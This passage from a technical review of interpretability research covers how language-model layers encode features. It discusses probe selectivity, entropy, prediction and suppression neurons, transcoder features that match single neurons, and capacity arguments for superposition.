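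As a control, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each collection before cutting it into passages, which preserved token frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning. The dimension then stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. The peak therefore seems to depend on structure in language that the models have learned to process.

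Probes suggest that information about sentence length declined around the start of the peak. Probes for correct word order and for whether a sentence makes sense reached roughly their best accuracy during the peak and mostly kept it afterwards. Across fifteen combinations of model and text collection, an earlier peak was associated with better next-token prediction (rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the model's average surprisal).

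The steady accuracy after the peak suggests that late layers still contain the information about word order and meaning, so a decline in selective neurons there wouldn't necessarily mean the information was lost. This is relevant to proposition (b), that later layers spread information over many neurons, but probes on the whole stream can't show how many neurons carry it.

### Entropy and the quality of text embeddings

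In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested which layer gives the most useful representation of a text by using each layer's activations as input to 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

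This comparison slightly favours the intermediate layers, because it sets the best of many layers against the last layer alone. But a 16% improvement averaged over many tasks is unlikely to be luck. A more plausible explanation, which the paper also gives, is that the last layer is specialised for predicting the next token, so it is less useful for other purposes.

Skean and colleagues also measured how evenly the activations are spread over different directions. They put the activation vectors in the rows of a matrix *Z*, calculated the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and used the entropy

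$$S = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. In models that predict the next token, it falls in the middle layers. The paper calls this drop a "compression valley".

This result and Cheng and colleagues' finding that the middle layers expand can both be true, because entropy and intrinsic dimension measure different things. Suppose that a set of points has a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along each of 20 others. Its intrinsic dimension is 21, because all 21 values are needed to locate a point. Its entropy corresponds to about 2.6 equally strong directions, because one axis accounts for five sixths of the variance. The studies also used different sets of points. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many passages, while one of Skean and colleagues' main measures compares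 the tokens within a single passage.

The middle layers can therefore be both high-dimensional and compressed. Neither result was designed to test whether these layers use dedicated neurons, and anyone who wanted to use such measures to infer this would first have to decide which result to rely on.

### Probes for word properties and relations

Tikhomirova and Wulff measured probe selectivity, the difference between a probe's performance on real and on randomly assigned labels, for 58 properties of words in ten models. Selectivity was never highest in the final layer. In the five models that predict the next token, fewer than 1% of the layers with the highest selectivity were in the last fifth of the network.

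The rest of the profile varied between models. Qwen3-32B's profile peaked sharply in the middle, while RoBERTa-large's was almost flat. The layers where word frequency was easiest to read generally came before those for properties such as concreteness or emotional tone, and this order was fairly consistent across models.

The profile also depended on how the researchers presented the words. It was more uneven and peaked later when they gave the model a word by itself. When they instead averaged the word's activations over 50 sentences that contained it, the probes kept 80–90% of their maximum selectivity through much of the network. Because the model was the same in both cases, a clear peak may partly reflect how researchers collect the activations.

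Some properties have two peaks. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of two Llama models. Some classifiers predicted properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible. Others predicted whether two things are related, such as a church and an organ, or whether an analogy is valid. The hardest analogy test included "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg", in which both pairs are related but the second is reversed.

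In the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters and 28 layers, properties of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. In the model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16, became harder to read, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. Both peaks are in the first half of the network, about 15–20% and 31–41% of the way through.

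The double peak was clearer in what the attention and MLP blocks add to the stream than in the stream itself. This is expected if the stream retains what earlier blocks wrote to it. A dip in a block's output shows only that the block adds little information about the relation at that point.

Bogdan attributes the second peak to scale, but the evidence comes from one large model and one small one. The large model had also been trained to follow instructions, which could have affected the result. The test of whether two objects are related used only sixty word pairs.

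The peak also moved to deeper layers when the text was longer. With about 100 words of unrelated text after the objects, Bogdan could still read the objects' properties and relations from the activations at the last word. In the large model, they were easiest to read from the stream around layer 35. The layer at which a feature is most readable therefore depends partly on how far back in the text it occurred.

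### Good predictions before the last layer

In ordinary text, nobody knows the correct probability of each possible next token, so researchers can only compare a prediction with the token that followed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using sequences of letters generated by hidden Markov models, for which the correct prediction can be calculated exactly. Each is a simple process with a few hidden states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next letter and the next state.

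Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. The models had to work out the pattern from the sequence alone. The researchers then trained tuned lenses in the usual way, to match each model's final output. The lens predictions from early-to-middle layers were closer to the correct probabilities than the final output was.

The later layers seem to make the prediction worse. Balcells and colleagues suggest that these layers may be reintroducing expectations from ordinary text, which do not suit these artificial sequences. A lens can also average out random errors in the output it is trained to match, which might explain some of the improvement. But this would not easily explain why the best predictions come from early-to-middle layers.

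Linear probes could also recover the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Their accuracy rose in the early-to-middle layers and stayed high, so late layers still contained the information even though the final output did not fully use it. However, the researchers had chosen processes that language models predict well. There is no equivalent test on natural text, where later layers generally improve the prediction.

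### What a rotation changes

None of these measures can show whether a layer's features have dedicated neurons. Suppose that a layer has four neurons, each of which is active for only one kind of text. Multiplying its activation vectors by a suitable rotation matrix *R* gives the following values:

| Text | Original activations | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
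| German | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| Code | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| Legal | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

Before the rotation, the first neuron identifies French text perfectly. After the rotation, no single coordinate does, because the first has the same value for all four kinds of text and each of the others has the same value for French as for one other kind. With 4,096 neurons, a similar rotation would leave each coordinate with 1/64 of the original signal.

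A linear probe can identify French just as well as before. It originally needed to read only the first neuron, and now it can add up all four coordinates and halve the result, which gives 1 for French and 0 for everything else. In general, if a probe uses weights *w* on an activation vector *h*, then

$$w \cdot h + b = (Rw)\cdot(Rh) + b$$

so a probe with weights *Rw* gives exactly the same answers on the rotated activations. A tuned lens can likewise absorb the rotation into its matrix $A_\ell$, and a probe that is itself a small neural network can undo it in its first layer.

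Intrinsic dimension does not change either, because it depends only on distances between points, and

$$\|Rx - Ry\| = \|x - y\|$$

The entropy of Skean and colleagues depends on the matrix $ZZ^\top$. Rotating every row of *Z* gives $ZR^\top$, and

$$(ZR^\top)(ZR^\top)^\top = ZR^\top RZ^\top = ZZ^\top$$

so the entropy stays the same too. (Some details of a study can break the exact equality, such as rescaling each coordinate separately before training a probe, but this does not make the result a measure of neuron selectivity.)

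Two layers could therefore have the same probe accuracy, intrinsic dimension and entropy even if each feature had its own neuron in one layer and was spread over all the neurons in the other. Similarly, any of these measures could peak in layers with highly selective neurons, in layers without any, or in a network where neuron selectivity was the same in every layer.

MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but a measure that gives the same result for any choice of axes cannot detect whether features line up with that basis. The studies also mostly measured the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons. Bogdan measured MLP blocks at their output, after $W_{\text{out}}$ had mixed the neurons' activations.

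Whole-layer probes are useful alongside *k*-sparse ones. If a few neurons are no longer enough to identify French text in a late layer, a probe on all of that layer's neurons can show whether the neurons together still carry the information.

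## Individual neurons in the second half of the network

Whole-layer measurements cannot show whether codes become distributed after the middle of a model, so the evidence has to come from individual neurons. Some late neurons seem to adjust the next-token prediction in groups, which is the main evidence that codes do become distributed, but many transcoder features in later layers closely match single neurons, which is the main evidence against it.

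### Four proposed stages of inference

Lad and colleagues tested how much a model depends on each of its layers by deleting a layer or swapping it with its neighbour in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models mostly kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. However, deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, and swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia. For the layers in between, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

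From these results and further measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they proposed that inference has four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention concentrates on the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
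| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Adjust the prediction and remove features that are no longer useful | In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that the stages describe averages over many tokens. The boundary at the midpoint may be less sharp than it looks, because it partly depends on the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens inaccurate in the earlier layers of several models, and using their tuned lens, they saw Pythia's predictions improve with depth.

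The deletion experiments don't show whether features are spread over many neurons, because deleting a layer removes all its neurons at once. If a model tolerates the loss of a layer, most of what it needs must be elsewhere, in other layers or in the residual stream. Support for proposition (b), that later layers spread information over many neurons, has to come from the neurons that promote and suppress tokens.

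### Prediction and suppression neurons

Lad and colleagues identified these neurons with a method from the GPT-2 study by Gurnee and colleagues. It combines the kurtosis of $c_v$, the similarity between a neuron's output direction and each token's vector, with the skew of the same similarities. The skew shows whether the neuron mostly raises or lowers the tokens it affects most:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\left(\frac{c_v-\bar c}{s}\right)^3$$

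Skew uses the third power, so it keeps the sign of each deviation from the mean, which the fourth power in kurtosis removes. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but prediction neurons have positive skew and suppression neurons have negative skew. Gurnee and colleagues also describe partition neurons, which affect most of the vocabulary. One promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't.

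In all five 24-layer GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the halfway point, until suppression neurons abruptly took over at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. Lad and colleagues found this pattern across 11 models, with the number of prediction neurons peaking about 85% of the way through the network.

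Prediction and suppression neurons are a minority even where they are most common. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of neurons per layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2. Some of the increase with depth may occur because kurtosis measures only direct effects on the output.

The GPT-2 study was mainly a search for universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. For each neuron *i* in one model, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the most similar neuron in each of the other models *m* and calculated the excess correlation:

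$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between the activations of neuron *i* and neuron *j* of model *m*, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the same quantity after a random rotation of the neurons in each layer of *m*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the excess correlation, which leaves out similarity that any set of axes would show. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in one 24-layer model had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with about 4% in a smaller GPT-2 model.

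Most universal neurons that the researchers examined had a clear interpretation, and several families were concentrated at particular depths:

| Family | What the neurons respond to or affect | Where they are most common in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Position | The token's place in the text | First three layers |
| Previous token | The token before the current one | Layers 5 to 7 |
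| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular region |
| Prediction | Promote a related set of tokens | Second half, increasingly until near the end |
| Suppression | Suppress a related set of tokens | Last few layers |

Almost all the universal neurons in later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. If late layers spread every feature over an arbitrary mixture of neurons, independently trained models would be unlikely to develop the same individual neurons. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five models during training and found that universal neurons became more numerous, especially in deeper layers. Ablating them significantly increased the loss. However, so few neurons are universal that we can infer little from them about a typical late neuron.

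### Many neurons, one prediction

Gurnee and colleagues found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens, such as years. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, is often active just before "1970". The researchers suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many imperfect neurons together give the model a more reliable estimate.

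Their effects can add up because each neuron contributes separately to a token's score, or logit. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the neurons change the logit of token *v* by

$$\Delta z_v = \sum_i a_i\,(w_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_v)$$

where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation, $w_{\text{out},i}$ its output direction and $u_v$ the vector for the token. Suppose that ten neurons promote years and nothing else. Each neuron's activation is on average 1 higher when the next token is a year, but varies with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, one neuron gives the right answer 69% of the time. If the neurons' errors are independent, the sum of all ten differs by 10 on average and has a standard deviation of only about 3.2. A threshold on the sum is right 94% of the time.

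This code is distributed in the sense that reading it accurately takes several neurons, but each neuron in the example has a single, easily described effect. A *k*-sparse probe for "the next token is a year" would improve steeply as it used more neurons, and the kurtosis of each neuron's output would be high. The "hot dog" neurons in the earlier example differed in that none was a useful detector by itself.

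Real prediction neurons may each respond to several input features, even if their effect on the output is narrow. Gurnee and colleagues found that few of the neurons that seem to duplicate one another have nearly identical weights. These neurons may be independent estimates of the same thing, or they may share a common feature while each also responds to different rare ones, which would make them polysemantic.

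Lad and colleagues tested whether neurons jointly predict the ending "-ing". They trained probes on the activations of 32 very active prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that combined the best neurons always outperformed probes on single neurons. Probes that combined prediction neurons even exceeded the model's own average accuracy, although answering one yes-or-no question is easier than choosing a token from the whole vocabulary, as the model must.

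The advantage of combining neurons is weak evidence of a change after the middle of the network, because the experiment did not include earlier layers for comparison. In Pythia, even randomly chosen neurons gave much better results in groups of eight than singly. Some single suppression neurons in the "-ing" test did about as well as the model itself, so reading the ending did not require a large group.

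Prediction neurons also carry different information from the context neurons in the middle layers, as the shared code did in the German neuron example. So twenty late neurons that promote French words are not a distributed version of one middle neuron that indicates French text.

Some late neurons have one clear function that isn't tied to particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 that adds a large vector to the residual stream but has almost no direct effect on any logit, because the unembedding matrix maps that vector to nearly zero. The vector makes the residual stream larger, and the final rescaling divides the stream by its overall size. This reduces the differences between logits and makes the model less certain, usually without much change in the ranking of tokens. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes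 the model more certain. A search for neurons that respond to a topic or promote certain words would miss both neurons.

### Transcoder features that match one neuron

The studies of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi start with neurons and examine what they do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) starts with the features that transcoders had learned and checks how many of them match a single neuron. A transcoder can use any direction as a feature, so if late layers spread most features over many neurons, few of the transcoder features in those layers should match a single neuron.

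Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The neurons in these models are gated. For an input *x*, each computes

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$$

When *g* is large, σ(*g*) is close to *g*, so *a* is roughly *gu* and changes fastest along the input direction $u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$. If *g* and *u* are of similar size, this direction is close to that of $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when *u* is positive and $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when *u* is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones.

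A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its input direction *e* and its output direction *d* both match the same neuron. Ignoring signs, the condition is

$$\cos(e,\; w_{\text{up}} \pm w_{\text{gate}}) > \tau, \qquad \cos(d,\; w_{\text{down}}) > \tau$$

where $w_{\text{down}}$ is the neuron's output direction and the threshold τ is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Such matches don't arise by chance. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the size of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, and even the best match among 20,000 random directions would be only about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a distinct cluster, so the exact threshold often matters little.

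In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the transcoder's feature activations in the earliest layers but more than half by the middle of the model. The table gives the average share for each half of every model, with τ = 0.7. The two smallest Gemma 3 models have two transcoders each, and the table shows results for the one with fewer active features per token.

| Model | First half | Second half |
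|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |

The share is higher in the second half for every model except Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. If codes generally became more distributed after the middle, the share should be lower there.

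However, the size of the increase depends heavily on the transcoder. In Gemma 3 1B, the figure rises from 27% in the first half of the network to 48% in the second with one transcoder, but only from 46% to 52% with the one that has more active features. The model is the same, so most of the apparent difference between its two halves comes from the choice of transcoder. The transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B are also a different type, whose features can write directly to later layers as well as their own.

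The percentages count activations, so they give more weight to features that fire often. Neuron features fire on average more than ten times as often as other features. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, they make up 7% of the features in the transcoder's dictionary but 53% of the activations. Most of the features this transcoder learned do not match a neuron, even in late layers.

Neuron features were also common among the features that affect the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski used nine transcoders to build attribution graphs, which estimate how active features contribute to a particular prediction. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder except the one for Llama 3.2 1B, which had about 38%. In the first third of the layers, they made up at most a third of the nodes. In Qwen 3 14B, though, the middle third had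 a larger share than the last (63% versus 53%) when the graphs kept the 25 most influential features per token.

In the Gemma 3 family, neuron features account for 58% of activations two thirds of the way through the 1B model and 83% at the same depth in the 27B model, with τ = 0.6. Their share of the dictionary rises from 6% to 37%. This share could rise even if neurons in both models were equally likely to have a matching feature, because the 27B model has about three times as many neurons per layer and both dictionaries have 262,144 features. The table shows no steady rise in the share of activations with model size, since the share in the second half of the network is smaller in the 12B model than in the 1B model.

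### How much depends on the transcoder

A transcoder feature may reflect how the transcoder was trained rather than how the model works. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about two thirds of the way through the network. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a closely matching one. When the dictionary had 256,000 features, about 20,400 were stable, and 62% of these were neuron features. Almost 90% of the neuron features were stable, but most other features were not.

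These transcoders used the TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each token. With JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own activation threshold, about 67,000 features were stable but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at most a fifth of the stable features matched a neuron. The rest might represent something real that the model spreads over several neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate them.

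They also compared how the transcoder and the original MLP block respond to small changes in the input, using the cosine similarity between their Jacobians, the matrices that describe these responses. In layer 22, the similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave nearly the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. This suggests that neuron features account for most of what the transcoder captures about the MLP's local behaviour, although a similarity of 0.3 leaves much unexplained.

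Many of the features that don't match neurons had changed little from their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a TopK transcoder with the neurons' own input directions, 92% of its features ended up at least moderately similar to a neuron in input direction (a cosine above 0.5), compared with 11% from a random start. The number of matches can therefore depend strongly on how the transcoder is initialized, not just on the language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that the share of features matching neurons in early layers varies with how the transcoder was trained, which makes the comparison between early and late layers less certain.

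A separate comparison of activations gives some evidence that single neurons predict features better in the second half of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected features whose output direction closely matched a neuron's, regardless of input direction, and measured how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The median AUC was at least 0.98 in layers 20, 25, 30 and 33 of Gemma 3 4B, but 0.91 in layer 5, 0.56 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 15. Each median comes from only about 30 features, and all the features come from one transcoder.

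### What a match with a neuron leaves open

A neuron feature does not necessarily show that a neuron is monosemantic. The criterion compares directions in the weights, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things also has an input and an output direction, so a transcoder can copy the neuron along with its polysemanticity.

To test how clear the neurons are, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts for each of two neurons and asked it to decide which of the two had responded to a further excerpt. They did the same for transcoder features. Neurons in layer 22 did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. A neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, so the feature may pick out the clearest part of what the neuron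 does.

One late feature in the study seems to need several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 responded, but none was specific to red. One also fires on words such as "transparent", another on words for various colours, and the last on similar-sounding tokens such as "ted". Two transcoder features whose strongest activations were all on "red" had output directions close to weighted combinations of a few neurons. For one feature, the best single neuron gave a cosine similarity of 0.73, and four neurons gave 0.85. They regard this as preliminary evidence that late neurons can be polysemantic in a way that a transcoder can resolve.

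In other cases, the neurons in a group are individually selective. Near the middle of Gemma 3 4B, some transcoder features fire at particular distances from the start of a line, which helps a model predict where the line will end. Of the eight clearest of these features in layer 20, seven closely follow the response of a single neuron. Each neuron responds most at its own position, and many neurons together cover the length of the line.

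Transcoders had their clearest advantage on bigrams, or two-word phrases such as "public health". For each of 1,500 bigrams, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished the phrase from its separate words. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the chosen features and none of the chosen neurons. As with the compound-word neurons in Pythia, a neuron could distinguish the phrase from its separate words without being dedicated to the phrase.

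The 75.6% comes from a single transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder reached 21.7% and another only 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. More importantly, the test covered only the first six layers of each model. It supports the view that early neurons detect phrases jointly, but does not show what happens to this distributed code in later layers.

The evidence on neuron features also comes mainly from dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP neurons. Many recent models instead send each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one layer of such a model and found a matching feature for only about a quarter of the neurons.

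### What a direct test would need

Late layers contain distributed codes. Groups of neurons jointly promote the same tokens, and the case of "red" suggests that some meanings are clearer in a combination of neurons than in any one of them. But these examples do not show that codes generally become more distributed after the middle. In most of the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, features that match single neurons account for more of the activity in the second half than in the first. This result contradicts a general return to distributed codes, but it does not show that the late neurons are monosemantic.

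A direct test would follow the same features through every layer of a model, with *k*-sparse probes for a range of *k* and a probe on all the layer's neurons. The possible results after the middle have different meanings:

| Best single neuron | All neurons together | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | Still accurate | The feature still has a dedicated code |
| Less accurate | Still accurate | The code has become more distributed, as proposition (b) claims |
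| Less accurate | Less accurate | The neurons carry less information about the feature |

The published probing results do not break down scores by layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran probes at every layer for 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text. In Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.877 with one neuron and 0.919 with sixteen, so one neuron often did nearly as well as sixteen. But each task's score comes from its best layer, as in the Pythia study, so these averages do not show whether this gap widens in later layers.

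Such a test would have to include features of both the next token and the text so far, and the neurons selected by the probes would also need testing on ordinary text.

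## Why some features get their own neuron and others are spread out

The usual explanation for these differences between features is limited capacity. A layer has only so many neurons, so a feature gets its own only if sharing would do enough damage to justify dedicating a neuron to it.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. One network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were nearly always active, it represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. When features were rarely active, networks could store more of them than they had dimensions, because the nonlinearity could filter out much of the interference between features.

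### How much interference sharing causes

Suppose that a layer has *d* neurons and represents each feature *j* by a pattern of activation $v_j$, a vector of length 1. If a set *S* of features is active, each at strength 1, the layer's activation vector *h* is the sum of their patterns. Reading feature *i* then gives

$$v_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \in S,\; j \neq i} v_i \cdot v_j$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The sum on the right is the interference. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. The contributions therefore partly cancel, and *s* active features produce noise of about $\sqrt{s/d}$.

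The table shows the consequences for *d* = 1,000 if a later layer treats a feature as present whenever its reading is above 0.5.

| Features active at once | Noise | False alarms among a million absent features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | Practically none |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 0.5 | 160,000 |

The noise depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the layer can represent. A layer can therefore represent a huge number of rarely active features with little confusion, but a few hundred features that are all active together would be hard to tell apart.

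Features confined to different neurons don't overlap, so a dedicated neuron avoids this noise. But it leaves fewer neurons for the other features to share. If the layer reserved 900 of its 1,000 neurons, ten active features sharing the other 100 would produce noise of 0.32 instead of 0.1. Dedicated neurons are therefore best used for features that matter a lot or would often interfere with others.

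The calculation is only a rough guide to MLP neurons because it describes how a layer stores features the model has already computed, while MLP neurons also compute new ones. Gurnee and colleagues note in an appendix that the nonlinearity adds its own interference, which researchers understand less well.

### Word combinations and contexts

There are very many two-word combinations, but exactly one ends at any given token. If the current words are "social security", they cannot also be "prime factors". Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes the combinations unusually easy to represent with shared neurons.

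A simplified code shows why some features are spread across neurons. The smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons per layer, which can form more than 1.4 billion groups of three. Suppose that each phrase activates its own group, with every neuron in the group at strength 1. The activations in a group sum to 3 for that group's phrase. Any other phrase activates at most two of those neurons, for a sum of at most 2, so a threshold of 2.5 always separates the right phrase from the others.

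The code fails if two phrases can occur at once. Two wrong phrases that each share two neurons with a group can together raise the group's sum to 4, above the value for the right phrase. The geometric model that places features around a circle also works only when one feature is active at a time. With twenty features on the circle, two neighbours that are active together each give a reading of about 20 instead of 1. If two opposite features are active together, they cancel and every reading is 0.

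Rarity helps for the same reason. If two independent features each occur on a fraction *p* of tokens, they coincide on a fraction *p*². If both become a hundred times as common, each is useful a hundred times as often, but they coincide ten thousand times as often. According to Gurnee and colleagues, features in toy networks can overlap if they rarely occur together, but tend not to if they often do.

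A context feature such as "this text is French" is active throughout a document, alongside features for the document's topic, its type and whatever phrase occurs at each token. If it shared neurons with these features, it would add a small error to their readings on every token, always in the same direction. When a model averages evidence from 100 tokens, independent errors of 0.1 shrink to about 0.01, but a constant error of 0.03 stays at 0.03.

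Context features are also harder to read from shared neurons because they are often a matter of degree. A phrase detector can check for two particular words, so its signal differs clearly between present and absent. Evidence that a text is French builds up from many small clues, so the model may represent it as something closer to a probability. A weak signal for French would then be easy to confuse with interference from another feature. In toy networks with continuous features, two dimensions rarely held more than five features.

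The argument for dedicated context neurons is weaker than the one for shared phrase detectors, because many contexts also exclude one another. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one neuron could respond to both Python code and romance novels. Another part of the model could distinguish the two, so the overlap would cause little confusion. They also concede that it is less clear whether toy-model results about important features apply to features that are either present or absent.

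### From features to layers

On this argument, whether a feature gets its own neuron depends on how many features there are, how often they occur, which ones occur together and how much each improves the model's predictions. Depth is not itself a factor, so selectivity would vary by layer only if the model put features with different statistics in different layers.

Pythia seems to do this to some extent. It can detect phrases in early layers but has to combine more evidence before it can recognise a context. This order would lead to shared codes in early layers and dedicated neurons in middle layers. By the same argument, if the model detected new phrases in its late layers, we would expect shared codes there too.

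The capacity argument is harder to apply to late layers, and it doesn't imply that codes become distributed again after the middle. Only one token comes next, which should let features for different tokens share neurons with little interference. But the model has to keep several candidates active with different strengths until the end, so sharing neurons should cause more interference.

Voita and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain the opposite pattern, the dedicated token detectors in OPT's early layers. Single tokens exclude one another just as phrases do, so exclusivity allows neurons to be shared but doesn't require it. A model with enough neurons can still use dedicated ones.

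Researchers could separate the effect of feature type from that of depth by comparing features within one layer. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each feature occurs and how often features occur together, then check whether common, overlapping features can be read from fewer neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did not run this comparison.

### Neurons that different models share

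Dravid and colleagues' study of Rosetta Neurons is the most extensive attempt to connect the capacity argument to real models. They paired models of similar size from Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and ran the same text of about 10 million tokens through both models in each pair. They counted two neurons, one from each model, as a match if each correlated more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model. When they scrambled the order of one model's activations, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

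The number of matches *R* grew with the average number of neurons *N* in the two models as

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5\text{–}0.7$$

The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that fifty-fold increase, the formula gives 7 to 15 times as many matched neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest model. Several families of vision models showed similar growth.

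To explain these exponents, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as dividing a limited budget among features. They rank features by importance and assume that importance falls as $r^{-\beta}$, where *r* is the rank and β is greater than 1. The isolation score $q_r$ says how cleanly the best neuron for feature *r* represents it. It is the share of the neuron's variance that comes from the feature, divided by the share that comes from everything else. The network then solves

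$$\max_{q_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+q_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r q_r \le \kappa N$$

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a messy signal helps more than improving one that is already clean. At the best solution, a little extra isolation is worth the same for every feature that gets any, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+q_r)$ is constant. This gives

$$q_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

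for features up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero for the rest. For example, with β = 2 and a cutoff of 100, the tenth most important feature has a score of 99, the fiftieth has 3 and the eightieth has about 0.6. Features beyond the hundredth have no neuron that isolates them even partly and must use a shared code.

Two models trained on similar text should isolate roughly the same important features but mix the less important ones differently. Under the study's simplifying assumptions, if a feature's best neuron has score *q* in both models, the correlation between those two neurons is $q/(1+q)$. This is 0.99 for a score of 99 but only 0.75 for a score of 3. Neurons that match across models should therefore mostly be those that isolate a feature well.

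The cutoff and the number of features above any fixed isolation score both grow roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$. With β = 2, doubling either takes about four times as many neurons. The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. But the researchers had no separate measurement of how important features are in real text, so they could use the exponents to infer what β would have to be if the model is right, but not to test the model.

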